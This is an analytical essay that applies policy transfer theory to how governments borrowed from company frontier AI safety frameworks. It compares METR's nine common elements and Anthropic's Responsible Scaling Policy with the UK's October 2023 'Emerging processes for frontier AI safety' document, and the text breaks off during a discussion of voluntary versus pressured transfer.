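# Policy transfer theory and how governments took up frontier AI safety practices

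## Policy transfer and the company frameworks governments drew on

Policy transfer is the use of knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting to make policy in another. Political scientists have studied it since the 1990s in fields including welfare, policing, public education and climate policy, usually by following a programme from the government that devised it to one that adopted it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a less typical case because some of the ideas came from companies. In September 2023 the companies that build these models began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are protocols describing the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when they appear. Governments have since written guidance, founded testing institutes and passed laws on the subject. Some of these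 measures follow the company documents closely, while others share little more than their vocabulary.

Policy transfer theory classifies borrowed policies by how closely they follow the original, and lists reasons why they might follow it closely or loosely. No published study appears to apply the theory to frontier safety frameworks, although *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) applies it to the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. Any label below from the theory's scale, such as "copy" or "hybrid", is therefore an interpretation of the government document's text unless a named source applies it.

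### Policy transfer and lesson-drawing

*Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) gives the usual definition of policy transfer, a process in which "knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas in one political setting" is used to develop the same kinds of things in another. The first setting may be a foreign country, and it may also be in the past.

Lesson-drawing is an older and narrower idea than policy transfer. Rose (1991), in *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, asked under what circumstances, and to what extent, a programme that is effective in one place can transfer to another. In his account, policymakers normally look for new knowledge only when they are dissatisfied with the status quo. They scan programmes in effect elsewhere and end with a prospective evaluation, an estimate of what would happen if they adopted one at home. Where they look depends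 on which places seem close to their own, on networks of experts, on how far governments depend on one another and on the authority of intergovernmental bodies. Rose saw lesson-drawing as part of a political contest, with no guarantee that a lesson will be both desirable and practical.

*What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?*, a 2011 review by Benson and Jordan, traces how the research developed. American scholars first studied diffusion, the spread of a policy from one state or city to the next, but critics complained that this work ignored the many different processes behind the spread. Rose's approach returned attention to the decision-maker, but critics objected that it assumed the decision-maker was rational and free to choose. A government that adopts a reform because a lender demands it has drawn no lesson in Rose's sense. Dolowitz and Marsh coined the wider term "policy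 transfer" in 1996 to cover both voluntary adoption and cases in which one government or supranational body pushes or forces another to adopt a policy.

Dolowitz and Marsh treat lesson-drawing as the voluntary part of policy transfer. Other scholars disagree. In *Learning Lessons, Policy Transfer and the International Diffusion of Policy Ideas*, Stone (2001) reports that Ed Page treated lesson-drawing as the broader concept, while Richard Freeman put both under diffusion. She suspects that scholars are partly marking out academic turf. Dolowitz and Marsh's ordering suits this subject better because it leaves open whether a government chose a model or felt obliged to adopt it.

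Benson and Jordan organise the research around six questions, which Dolowitz and Marsh had posed in 1996:

- Who transfers policy? The original list had elected officials, political parties, civil servants, pressure groups, policy entrepreneurs and experts, and supranational institutions.
- Why do they do it? Motives include dissatisfaction, public disquiet, uncertainty, political competition and the need to legitimate a decision. Pressure from outside is the other kind of cause.
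- What moves? It can be a goal, the content of a policy, an instrument, an administrative technique, an institution, an ideology or an idea. It can also be a negative lesson about what to avoid.
- From where? Policymakers tend to look first at their own past and then abroad, especially at places with a name for innovation.
- To what degree? The scale runs from copying through emulation and mixtures of several models to bare inspiration.
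- Under what constraints? A complex programme travels badly. So does one that clashes with earlier decisions, existing institutions or the ruling ideology, or that needs money and expertise which the adopter lacks.

Answering these questions does not produce firm predictions. Benson and Jordan concede that it is still very hard to generalise about transfer. In their example, the European Union pressed hard environmental goals on its members, yet national policies converged only a little. But two of their observations do offer a rough guide. Researchers had found few clear cases outside Europe of outright copying of policies, institutions or programmes, while norms and ideas seemed to meet fewer institutional obstacles as they moved through networks. Someone who knew only this literature would expect governments to take up the idea of a frontier safety framework more often than its institutions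 and procedures.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks describe how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced systems before and during deployment. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The standard source for the details is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that studies AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It found nine recurring elements, which together make up the developer template that a government's text can be compared with.

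| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of a specific ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures against theft of the weights, the learned parameters that let anyone who holds them run the model | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on the model's behaviour that keep users from its dangerous abilities | 11 | 12 |
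| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back or withdraw a model for want of safeguards | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model for the same reason | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | Testing that tries to draw out everything the model can do, so that results do not understate it | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often tests take place: during training, before release, after release | 9 | 9 |
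| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of whether the company keeps to the framework | 10 | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the company will revise the framework | 12 | 12 |

The March figures come from the previous edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the nine months between editions, the companies that had lagged behind moved closer to the template. xAI added a condition for halting deployment, NVIDIA added one for halting development, and both added provisions on accountability.

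Only six of the twelve frameworks in the December table have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has four. The template is thus a composite that half the companies' own frameworks do not match, and a government text without a halt condition is closer to Cohere's framework than to Anthropic's. The table also sets a low bar, since METR counts stated intentions for several of the elements. The frameworks differ in how they define tiers of risk, how often tests take place and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. As a last resort, some include deleting the weights and others only a pause in development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all twelve and describes many commitments as too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. A hypothetical company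 with the best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent on its scale, three times the median.

Seven of the nine elements form a single sequence, which the other two, accountability and updating, support. The sequence runs from a capability threshold to an evaluation to a required safeguard, and ends in a halt if the safeguard is missing. METR's table lists no capability thresholds for Naver, Cohere or NVIDIA, so their documents lack the first step.

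OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons is an example of this chain. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each category of risk that OpenAI tracks. As METR quotes the framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help is measured against what such a person could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs tests designed to detect whether a new model has reached that level. If it has, OpenAI must apply suitable security controls while still developing the model, and must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

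A model reaches the higher, Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can complete the whole process of engineering a biological agent through connected laboratory equipment without human involvement. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so the stop applies to development as well as release.

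Both kinds of stop have since occurred. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company says it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which is a broader reason than crossing one threshold.

### Where the template came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, originated the concept in 2023 and discussed it with several parties. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed a week later. It explained the idea and named five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The first four are already the core sequence. METR drew up the list of nine in August 2024 by comparing three existing frameworks, so it both proposed the concept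 and wrote the list people now use to describe it.

METR's 2023 text includes a worked example that is stricter than OpenAI's later rule. If a model could help someone build a bioweapon, METR wrote, its developer would need to ensure that no user could get such help from it and that nobody could steal the weights or otherwise get round those restrictions. If the developer couldn't prevent users from getting this help, it could not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it couldn't prevent theft or other ways round the restrictions, it would have to secure the weights as far as possible and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. METR also wrote that a developer might in some scenarios carry on anyway if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptably high, had exhausted other options such as lobbying for regulation, and told its staff, its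 board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating and leading the development of the approach, but loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous biological material. Each level has its own safety and security standards, and Anthropic placed its models of the time at the second level. The third would cover systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show low-level autonomy. If the company's models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the standards, the scheme implicitly required it to pause training temporarily. The first company framework, which legislatures drew on years later, was therefore itself adapted from public regulation in another field.

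Officials took part in the discussion of responsible scaling from the start. METR's September 2023 text cited a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release by a California state senator on the subject. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that ministers advocated a protocol of this kind and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its own protocol. By then the government and the company were recommending the same thing under almost the same name, so it is hard to say which was following the other.

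OpenAI and Google DeepMind published detailed frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more companies joined them later. By March 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks, and it counted the same twelve in December 2025. According to METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no safety framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. The March 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also gives a count of twelve, the latest found. That count leaves out at least one detailed document from non-signatories. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness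 in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) describe a framework that the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

Although the total has stayed steady, the policies themselves have changed a good deal. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, up to version 3.4. METR's December 2025 table uses version 2.2, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interpreted version 3.0 as replacing commitments with a plan of action. Companies now also publish because the law requires it. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, as Anthropic noted when it released its own to comply. Future of Life Institute's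 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Because company documents from 2026 are partly a product of government policy, measuring what a government took from the companies requires comparing its text with the frameworks that existed when officials were drafting it.

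### Companies as a source of policy

The definition of policy transfer requires both the source and the recipient to be political settings. A company has a board and internal rules, but it has no electorate or territory, and it cannot legislate for anyone else. On a strict reading, the theory therefore does not cover a government that borrows from a company.

Policy transfer researchers have responded by widening the range of actors they consider. Dolowitz and Marsh included experts and policy entrepreneurs from the start, and in 2000 they added consultants, non-governmental institutions and transnational corporations. According to Benson and Jordan, later researchers added think tanks, philanthropic foundations and transnational networks of advocates and experts, after critics argued that the early work considered only national governments. Stone states that transfer occurs between the private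 and public sectors. She adds that think tanks, consultancies, foundations and universities can spread ideas but depend on other actors, above all officials, to turn them into policy.

METR fits this description well, since it supplied the concept and the vocabulary but had to rely on others for the rest. It has also spread the template from company to company. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, said that METR and SaferAI, another organisation of AI risk specialists, helped shape the framework it published in February 2025 (Zawya, *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework*). METR offers sample drafts and help to other developers who want them.

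The developers fit the theory less well. In the transfer literature, a corporation is typically an agent that helps carry a policy from one place to another. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the template as well as carrying it, so they are both source and agent. Stone's remark about the private and public sectors allows for this but leaves its implications open, and some of the theory's assumptions fail when the source is a firm.

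Rose's lesson-drawing starts from a programme that is effective in one place. In September 2023 no framework had any track record. METR presented these policies as a testbed for later regulation and hoped that "at some point" several developers would have field-tested ones. Officials who looked at the frameworks in the first year could judge the reasoning and the drafting, but they had almost no results to help them estimate what would happen in their own countries. Their use of the frameworks could be policy transfer in the broad sense, but hardly lesson-drawing as Rose described it.

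The content of a commitment also changes when a government adopts it from a company. A halt condition in a company framework is a promise about the company's own conduct. The company judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, and its board can amend the text. A government that adopts the same words must decide who checks the tests, who may order the halt and what happens to a developer that ignores it. If it leaves those points open, it copies the wording without the power that made the condition work inside the company, where managers could stop their own project. This problem seldom arises when one ministry borrows from another, because both have public authority. Benson and Jordan note that most research on constraints concerns transfer between national governments, and that nobody has yet established whether the same constraints apply beyond the state.

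A firm whose policy becomes the model for regulation will also be bound by that regulation, so it gains if the rule resembles what it already does. METR and Anthropic took different positions on this in 2023. Anthropic hoped that its framework would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". METR wrote that such policies were a first step for developers and were not "designed for policymakers", that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, and that regulators need not simply copy them, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. A rule that departs from a company's framework is therefore not by itself a sign that transfer failed, because the government may have asked for more.

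The last difficulty is proving that borrowing took place. Stone distinguishes transfer from convergence, in which countries become more alike with or without a direct link. To establish transfer, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* requires evidence of a directly borrowed template, technical assistance, shared professional networks, or a record of what policymakers decided and why. Similar texts can also result from similar administrative problems, widely shared norms, or the limited vocabulary for describing AI systems. Zhang and colleagues show how easily the two explanations can be confused. They write that jurisdictions around the world are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic AI risk, but they also describe a global convergence on the type of framework that AI companies were already using.

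Both statements can hold if they refer to different parts of a document. Any official who worries about dangerous AI will think of biological weapons and cyberattacks, so listing them in a government text is no evidence of what its drafters had read. It is much harder to explain as coincidence a text that grades models by tested capability, requires a safeguard for each grade, and stops developers who lack it. This core sequence is therefore better evidence of transfer than any list of risks.

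## Copying, emulation, hybrids and inspiration

The two best-known scales of how closely a borrowed policy follows its original come from Rose and from Dolowitz and Marsh, who use mostly the same terms but define some of them differently.

### The scale of degrees

Rose's 1991 article lists five ways of drawing a lesson. Copying means adopting, more or less intact, a programme already in effect elsewhere. Emulation, which Rose called adaptation in later work, also starts from a programme in one place but adjusts it for different circumstances. A hybrid combines elements of programmes from two places. Synthesis combines familiar elements of programmes from several places into a new whole. With inspiration, the foreign programme is only an intellectual stimulus, and the resulting policy has no counterpart elsewhere.

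Dolowitz and Marsh shortened the list to four in 2000. Copying is direct and complete transfer, and emulation is the transfer of the ideas behind a policy or programme. Combinations are mixtures of several policies, so they cover both Rose's hybrid and his synthesis. In inspiration, a policy elsewhere prompts a change, but the final result does not draw on the original. Below, "hybrid" means any mixture of two or more sources, because it matters very little whether a government text had two models or five.

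Two further outcomes are non-transfer and the borrowing of a label alone. In non-transfer, a government takes nothing from the outside model. Bulmer and Padgett (2005), in *Policy Transfer in the European Union*, describe a version they call abortive transfer, in which domestic opponents block a proposed borrowing. Non-transfer also covers a text that looks like a company framework but has no connection with one. Officials borrow only a label when they adopt a phrase such as "responsible scaling" without any of the tests or safeguards it stands for in the original.

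Scholars use "emulation" in four senses. Rose uses it to mean adoption with adjustments. For Dolowitz and Marsh, only the guiding idea has to transfer, so the adopter's policy may look quite different. Bulmer and Padgett put emulation next to copying at the top of their scale, and use it to mean borrowing a model more or less intact. Research on diffusion treats emulation as a cause of adoption rather than a degree of transfer. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, list it beside coercion, competition and learning. In this sense, a government emulates when it adopts what its peers regard as appropriate, whether or not it has evidence that the policy works.

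If a ministry keeps the sequence from threshold to halt in Anthropic's framework but writes its own risk levels, Rose would call this emulation, as would Dolowitz and Marsh. Bulmer and Padgett would not, because the ministry changed too much of the framework. A diffusion scholar would first ask why the ministry did it, and would call it learning if officials had weighed evidence that such frameworks reduce risk.

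Below, "emulation" means keeping a policy's design or guiding idea while adjusting the details to local conditions. This definition is close to Rose's and compatible with Dolowitz and Marsh's. "Conformity" refers to what diffusion scholars call emulation.

### A grid for fidelity

METR's nine elements make it possible to compare a government text with the company frameworks point by point. Each element receives one of three grades:

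- Absent: the text has no equivalent of the element.
- Named: the text mentions or recommends the element but leaves open what a developer would have to do.
- Working content: a developer could act on the text, and an outsider could ask whether the developer had done so.

A government that only tells developers to test dangerous models has named evaluation without saying how to do it. It gives the practice working content when it also specifies which abilities to test, at what stage, and what to do about a bad result. It can do this by setting a threshold itself or by telling companies what their own thresholds must contain. Counting both as working content is lenient, but METR is also lenient when it credits companies with stated intentions.

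The pattern of grades then determines the degree of transfer. The core sequence of threshold, evaluation, safeguard and halt counts most because it is the part of the template least likely to arise by chance. A step has working content if at least one of its elements does. Two steps are linked if the text makes one depend on the other, for example by requiring a safeguard after a certain test result.

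| Degree | Pattern in the government text |
|---|---|
| Copy | All seven elements of the core sequence have working content, and the particulars (levels, test intervals, wording) follow one source |
| Emulation | At least two linked steps have working content, but the particulars are the government's own; complete with all four steps, partial with two or three |
| Hybrid | At least two linked steps have working content, next to working content from another identifiable source |
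| Inspiration | Fewer than two linked steps have working content, but there is evidence that the company frameworks prompted the policy |
| Label alone | Terms from the frameworks appear with no working content behind them |
| Non-transfer | No evidence connects the text with the frameworks, however similar they look |

These cut-offs are a matter of judgment. Someone who thinks a framework without a halt condition no longer serves its purpose would reclassify every partial emulation as inspiration. It is therefore better to report the element grades along with the label, so that readers can apply different cut-offs. The grid also doesn't measure legal force, so a statute and a leaflet with the same content would get the same grades.

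Officials writing in 2023 could not have followed METR's list, which dates from August 2024. The list has also changed. An earlier edition had eight entries, with a single one for halting both development and deployment, and it began with "covered threat models", whereas the current edition begins with capability thresholds.

### What would prove a transfer

In *The Limitations of 'Policy Transfer' and 'Lesson Drawing' for Public Policy Research* (2003), James and Lodge doubted that policy transfer could be told apart from ordinary policymaking. Dolowitz and Marsh's definition covers any use of knowledge about policies in another setting, past or present. Officials hardly ever draft a policy without such knowledge, so nearly every policy would count as a transfer, and the term would add nothing to the description of any of them. James and Lodge similarly objected that Rose's lesson drawing,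 in which policymakers search for options, judge them and pick the most promising one, describes the same process as the conventional account of rational policymaking.

Their objection is strongest for inspiration, the lowest level on the scale. Dolowitz and Marsh define an inspired policy as one that does not draw on the original, so only testimony from the people involved could reveal the connection, not a comparison of the two texts. Closer borrowing leaves more traces, which five checks can detect.

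The first step in testing whether a policy drew on a source is to check the dates, because the source must have been available before drafting ended. Publication dates can be misleading, since officials often see drafts and talk to authors months before publication.

Citations and acknowledgements are the most direct evidence of borrowing, but their absence proves little. Guidance for general readers tends to have few references, and a ministry may not want to publicize that it took a rule from a company it is supposed to oversee.

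The more unusual the shared wording, the stronger the evidence that one text borrowed from another. Anthropic wrote in October 2023 that it hoped for a "race to the top" among developers, and two weeks later the British technology secretary used the same phrase in the House of Commons. The phrase is so common that its reuse is no evidence of borrowing. An odd technical detail shared by two texts is much better evidence.

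Contacts between drafters and authors, such as advisory posts, consultations and exchanged drafts, show only that officials had the opportunity to borrow.

The last check is whether another explanation fits equally well. The drafters may have reached the same design on their own, which would mean that no transfer took place. Or both texts may derive from a third, which would then be the source of the transfer.

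### The British document of October 2023

An early case for applying these categories is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, five days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It sets out nine processes that a developer's safety policy might include. The first is "responsible capability scaling", and the others are model evaluations and red teaming (tests in which people attack a system as an adversary would), information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, identifiers for AI-generated material, safety research, monitoring of misuse, and controls on training data.

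The government called the document a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations. It did not require or suggest any particular combination, and it told readers not to take the document as government policy "that must be enacted".

Anthropic had published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy 38 days earlier. The table compares the two. The British entries come mainly from the chapter on responsible capability scaling, along with the chapters it refers to on evaluation, security and misuse.

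| Element | Anthropic, September 2023 | UK government, October 2023 | Grade of the British text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | AI Safety Levels. The third covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeed at 50 per cent of a set of tasks testing autonomy | Companies set "risk thresholds" in advance, tied to dangerous capabilities and to testable observations on which several observers would agree | Working content |
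| Model weight security | At the third level, thieves without state backing are unlikely to succeed, and states can do so only at significant expense | Eight groups of security practices, largely general cyber, physical and personnel security | Working content |
| Deployment safeguards | At the third level, expert red teams must fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model; automated detection of misuse | Specific mitigations fixed in advance for each threshold; filters, access limits and identity checks; small or reversible releases first | Working content |
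| Halting deployment | Commitment to delay deployment until safeguards are ready | Proceed with certain steps only if mitigations are in place; prepare to reduce access to models already released | Working content |
| Halting development | Commitment to pause training; lock down the weights if a model has overshot its level | Prepare to pause training runs if a threshold is reached without the agreed mitigations | Working content |
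| Full elicitation | Tests use close to the best available techniques and allow for models that refuse to answer | Outside evaluators get enough time, the ability to fine-tune, and versions of the model without safety measures | Working content |
| Timing of evaluations | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Before, during and after training, then at regular intervals after release | Working content |
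| Accountability | A Responsible Scaling Officer reports quarterly to the board and to a separate trust | Board approval, named individuals responsible for key decisions, separated roles, outside verification | Working content |
| Updating | Board approval after consulting the trust, with each change recorded before it takes effect | Companies refine thresholds and evaluation methods from time to time | Named |

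The grade for elicitation is generous because the British instructions on drawing out a model's full abilities concern outside evaluators, not the company's own tests. A stricter reader could mark it "named" without changing the result, since the timing of tests alone gives the evaluation step working content. Updating gets the lower grade because the government asked companies to revise their thresholds but didn't describe a procedure for changing the whole policy.

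The British chapter on responsible capability scaling contains all four steps of the core sequence and links them as Anthropic did. A company following it would assess the model, compare the results with a threshold it had fixed beforehand, apply the mitigations it had promised for that threshold, and be ready to stop if those mitigations were missing. The chapter has the same design as Anthropic's policy but does not include Anthropic's safety levels, biosafety analogy or test interval. Under the rule above, it is therefore a complete emulation rather than a copy.

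Much of the difference arose because Anthropic was making promises about its own models and could say that Claude 2 belonged to the second level. The government had no models to classify, so it in effect wrote instructions for drafting a framework, describing what a good threshold would look like and leaving companies to write one.

The government also softened Anthropic's commitment to pause by advising companies to "make preparations" to pause. Some of these preparations resemble measures in Anthropic's policy, in which the company promises to manage its finances so that it can afford a pause and to keep existing models available to partners during one. The government suggested warning customers that their access might be reduced and planning how to limit the disruption.

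The British text is wider in scope than Anthropic's. Anthropic confined its commitments to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The government gave cyberattacks and fraud as examples of what a threshold might guard against, and added bias and discrimination to the list of things to test for. It also proposed a second risk assessment after safeguards are in place, and mentioned the test, familiar from British health and safety law, of whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable".

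The British text also added a role for government. Under Anthropic's policy, evaluation results go to the company's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Under the British text, a company would consult outsiders, including government, when setting thresholds. When a model reached a threshold, the company would tell the authorities and say what it proposed to do, then report again before releasing the model.

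The document as a whole is a hybrid. According to the UK government, many leading companies had committed to six of the nine processes in July 2023. That month, Anthropic and other developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. Anthropic noted that its own measures for second-level models overlapped substantially with those commitments. The British drafters put responsible capability scaling ahead of these six processes and added two of their own choosing, on misuse and on training data. Much of the security chapter is based on guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Protective Security Authority.

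### Where the British chapter came from

Resemblance alone is not enough to conclude that the government borrowed from Anthropic. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September. LBC's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit* (2023) reported that on 25 September Michelle Donelan spoke at Bletchley Park about "something that we call responsible capability scaling" and hoped that countries and companies would agree on it. Borrowing was possible, but six days is very little time for a department to read a new company policy, rename it and make it an aim of an international summit. Officials more likely knew the concept before Anthropic's version came out.

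No citation in the document settles the matter. Its seven footnotes cite works on subjects such as algorithm audits, bias and dataset documentation, but no company framework. The acknowledgements, however, list the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR's predecessor ARC Evals, among the organisations that commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. The government also showed the document to the companies before publishing it, so Anthropic at least had the chance to comment.

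Some of the shared wording is unusual enough to matter. Anthropic worried about "overshooting" a threshold, where a model passes the level of concern between two tests. It therefore designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still slightly below that level, and aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods). Since the company tested after every fourfold increase, a model that narrowly stayed below the warning level at one test should still be below the level of concern at the next. The British text likewise advises companies to mitigate the risk of "overshooting" with conservative thresholds and "intentionally lower buffer thresholds", but it leaves out the numbers.

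Both texts also treat possessing a dangerous model as a risk, even without releasing it, because someone might steal the weights. Officials could have thought of either point on their own, but chance is an unlikely explanation for both appearing in such similar terms and within the same four-step design.

The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement, records that on 4 September the government began formal talks with frontier AI organisations about the summit. One of the summit's five objectives concerned the measures that individual organisations should take. The statement also lists Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center among seven advisers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team then examining the risks of advanced models. On 19 September, the day of the statement, Anthropic credited the framework "being developed by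 Paul Christiano and ARC Evals" as a model for its own.

Independent invention is therefore very unlikely, but the two texts could have drawn separately on a common source, since Anthropic and the British government were both in touch with the people who originated the idea. The evidence supports the claim that the government emulated responsible scaling as ARC Evals and Anthropic had developed it by September 2023, but it does not show that anyone in Whitehall worked from Anthropic's text.

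The checks partly answer James and Lodge by making "transfer" a claim that can fail. It would have failed here if the British chapter had contained only a list of dangers, or if its drafters had had no dealings with the people behind the company frameworks. But James and Lodge are right that nothing in the evidence shows the officials doing anything out of the ordinary. They collected practices from companies, academics and civil society, circulated a draft and published the result, and the same acknowledgements are as good a sign of routine consultation as of policy transfer. Their objection does not rule out a claim about where the design of a text came from, because that claim does not require policy transfer to be a separate kind of policymaking.

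### The replies from the companies

The government had also asked the companies to publish policies of their own. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of 27 October, describes the replies as following a request that Donelan had made "last month" and lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A companion page, part of the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also lists Inflection. It shows that the request covered the same nine areas as the government's document, so the government had chosen the topics that the companies addressed.

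The press release overstated adoption when it called responsible capability scaling a new framework that several companies were "already putting into action". Before the summit opened, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* that only Anthropic had published such a policy. Google DeepMind was still preparing its approach to future models, OpenAI was working on a Risk-Informed Development Policy, and Microsoft simply referred to OpenAI's unfinished document.

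The design moved between organisations without its usual name, which OpenAI rejected. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (So8res, 2023) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a model's capabilities can increase dramatically "without significant increase in scale", for instance through better algorithms. The British term avoids this problem by putting "capability" before "scaling", whether or not the drafters chose it for that reason.

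The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published the review, which compared six of the replies with the government's document. Fifteen reviewers, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting and alignment, divided the document into 42 practices. A company received two points for each practice it met, one for each it possibly met, and none for each it did not meet. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82 per cent of the available points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75 per cent each, OpenAI with 74, Amazon with 58 and Meta with 48.

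The reviewers scored each reply by how well it fitted the British list. Seven of the 42 practices on the list belong to responsible capability scaling, so a sixth of the points depended on whether a company had something like the policy that Anthropic had just published. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that Anthropic did particularly well in that chapter and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly there. Anthropic led by seven percentage points, less than half of what the chapter was worth. Anthropic therefore did well partly because the government had adopted an approach that the company already followed.

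Anthropic did worse on the practices that the government had taken from other sources. It lost most of its points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking about users' data. None of the six companies invited outsiders to examine its training data, as the government had proposed, or met the government's standard for preparing for the worst cases of misuse. None did particularly well on sharing information with the authorities. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected that its wording was too loose to mean much.

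In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, So8res objected that a policy could match the government's list without being good, and would have given every company a failing grade. So8res welcomed the request as a modest step but found some things "glaringly missing" from it, such as independent risk assessments. The post also criticised responsible scaling, under which a company keeps building stronger models until some condition requires it to stop. So8res preferred that companies pause unless they could show a pressing need to continue.

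Matthew Gray, a contributor to the same post, found little to evaluate in the replies unless a company disputed the questions or gave an obviously foolish answer. In his reading, Meta disputed the questions at several points because it favours releasing model weights openly, while several of the British practices assume that the developer keeps control of them. The other companies mostly answered under the headings they had been given. Answers to a questionnaire tend to resemble it, so a likeness between these replies and the British document is poor evidence that the government borrowed from the companies.

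Anthropic's September policy listed "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US as one of its models. In October, the UK government recommended the company's approach, and Anthropic replied by presenting the September policy. It wrote that the policy was motivated by its wish to see all frontier developers adopt such a protocol.

Donelan described the exercise to the Commons on 9 November. She said that Britain had secured the publication of the main companies' policies along with "a catalogue of the possible policies", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She added that she had been advocating responsible capability scaling as a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers.

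The British government's catalogue described current practice, but companies without a policy could also draw on it to write one. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compares, only Anthropic's is older than the catalogue. On dates alone, the catalogue could have been a source for the other eleven.

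## Voluntary and pressured transfer

No outside power obliged the British government to recommend responsible capability scaling in October 2023. Other governments may have had less choice about what they adopted. Scholars of policy transfer have long asked how freely governments choose the policies they borrow, partly because they expect this to affect how closely the borrowed policy follows the original.

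### From lesson-drawing to imposition

Dolowitz and Marsh place transfers on a continuum. At one end is lesson-drawing by a perfectly rational government that is free to choose. At the other end is direct imposition, in which an outside power forces a policy on a government that does not want it. The cases in between include:

- Bounded rationality: officials choose freely, but with limited time and information. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, describe how policymakers rely on mental shortcuts, such as giving too much weight to examples that are very visible or look representative, and how they filter evidence through their ideology.
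- Indirect pressure: nobody gives an order, but countries depend on one another, and one country's policy has side effects that push others to respond. As Benson and Jordan recount, Dolowitz and Marsh already treated this as an indirect form of coercion in 1996.
- Treaty obligation: a government has to adopt a policy because of an agreement it joined earlier.
- Conditionality: a lender, a donor or a union of states offers money, membership or access to its market only to governments that adopt the policy.

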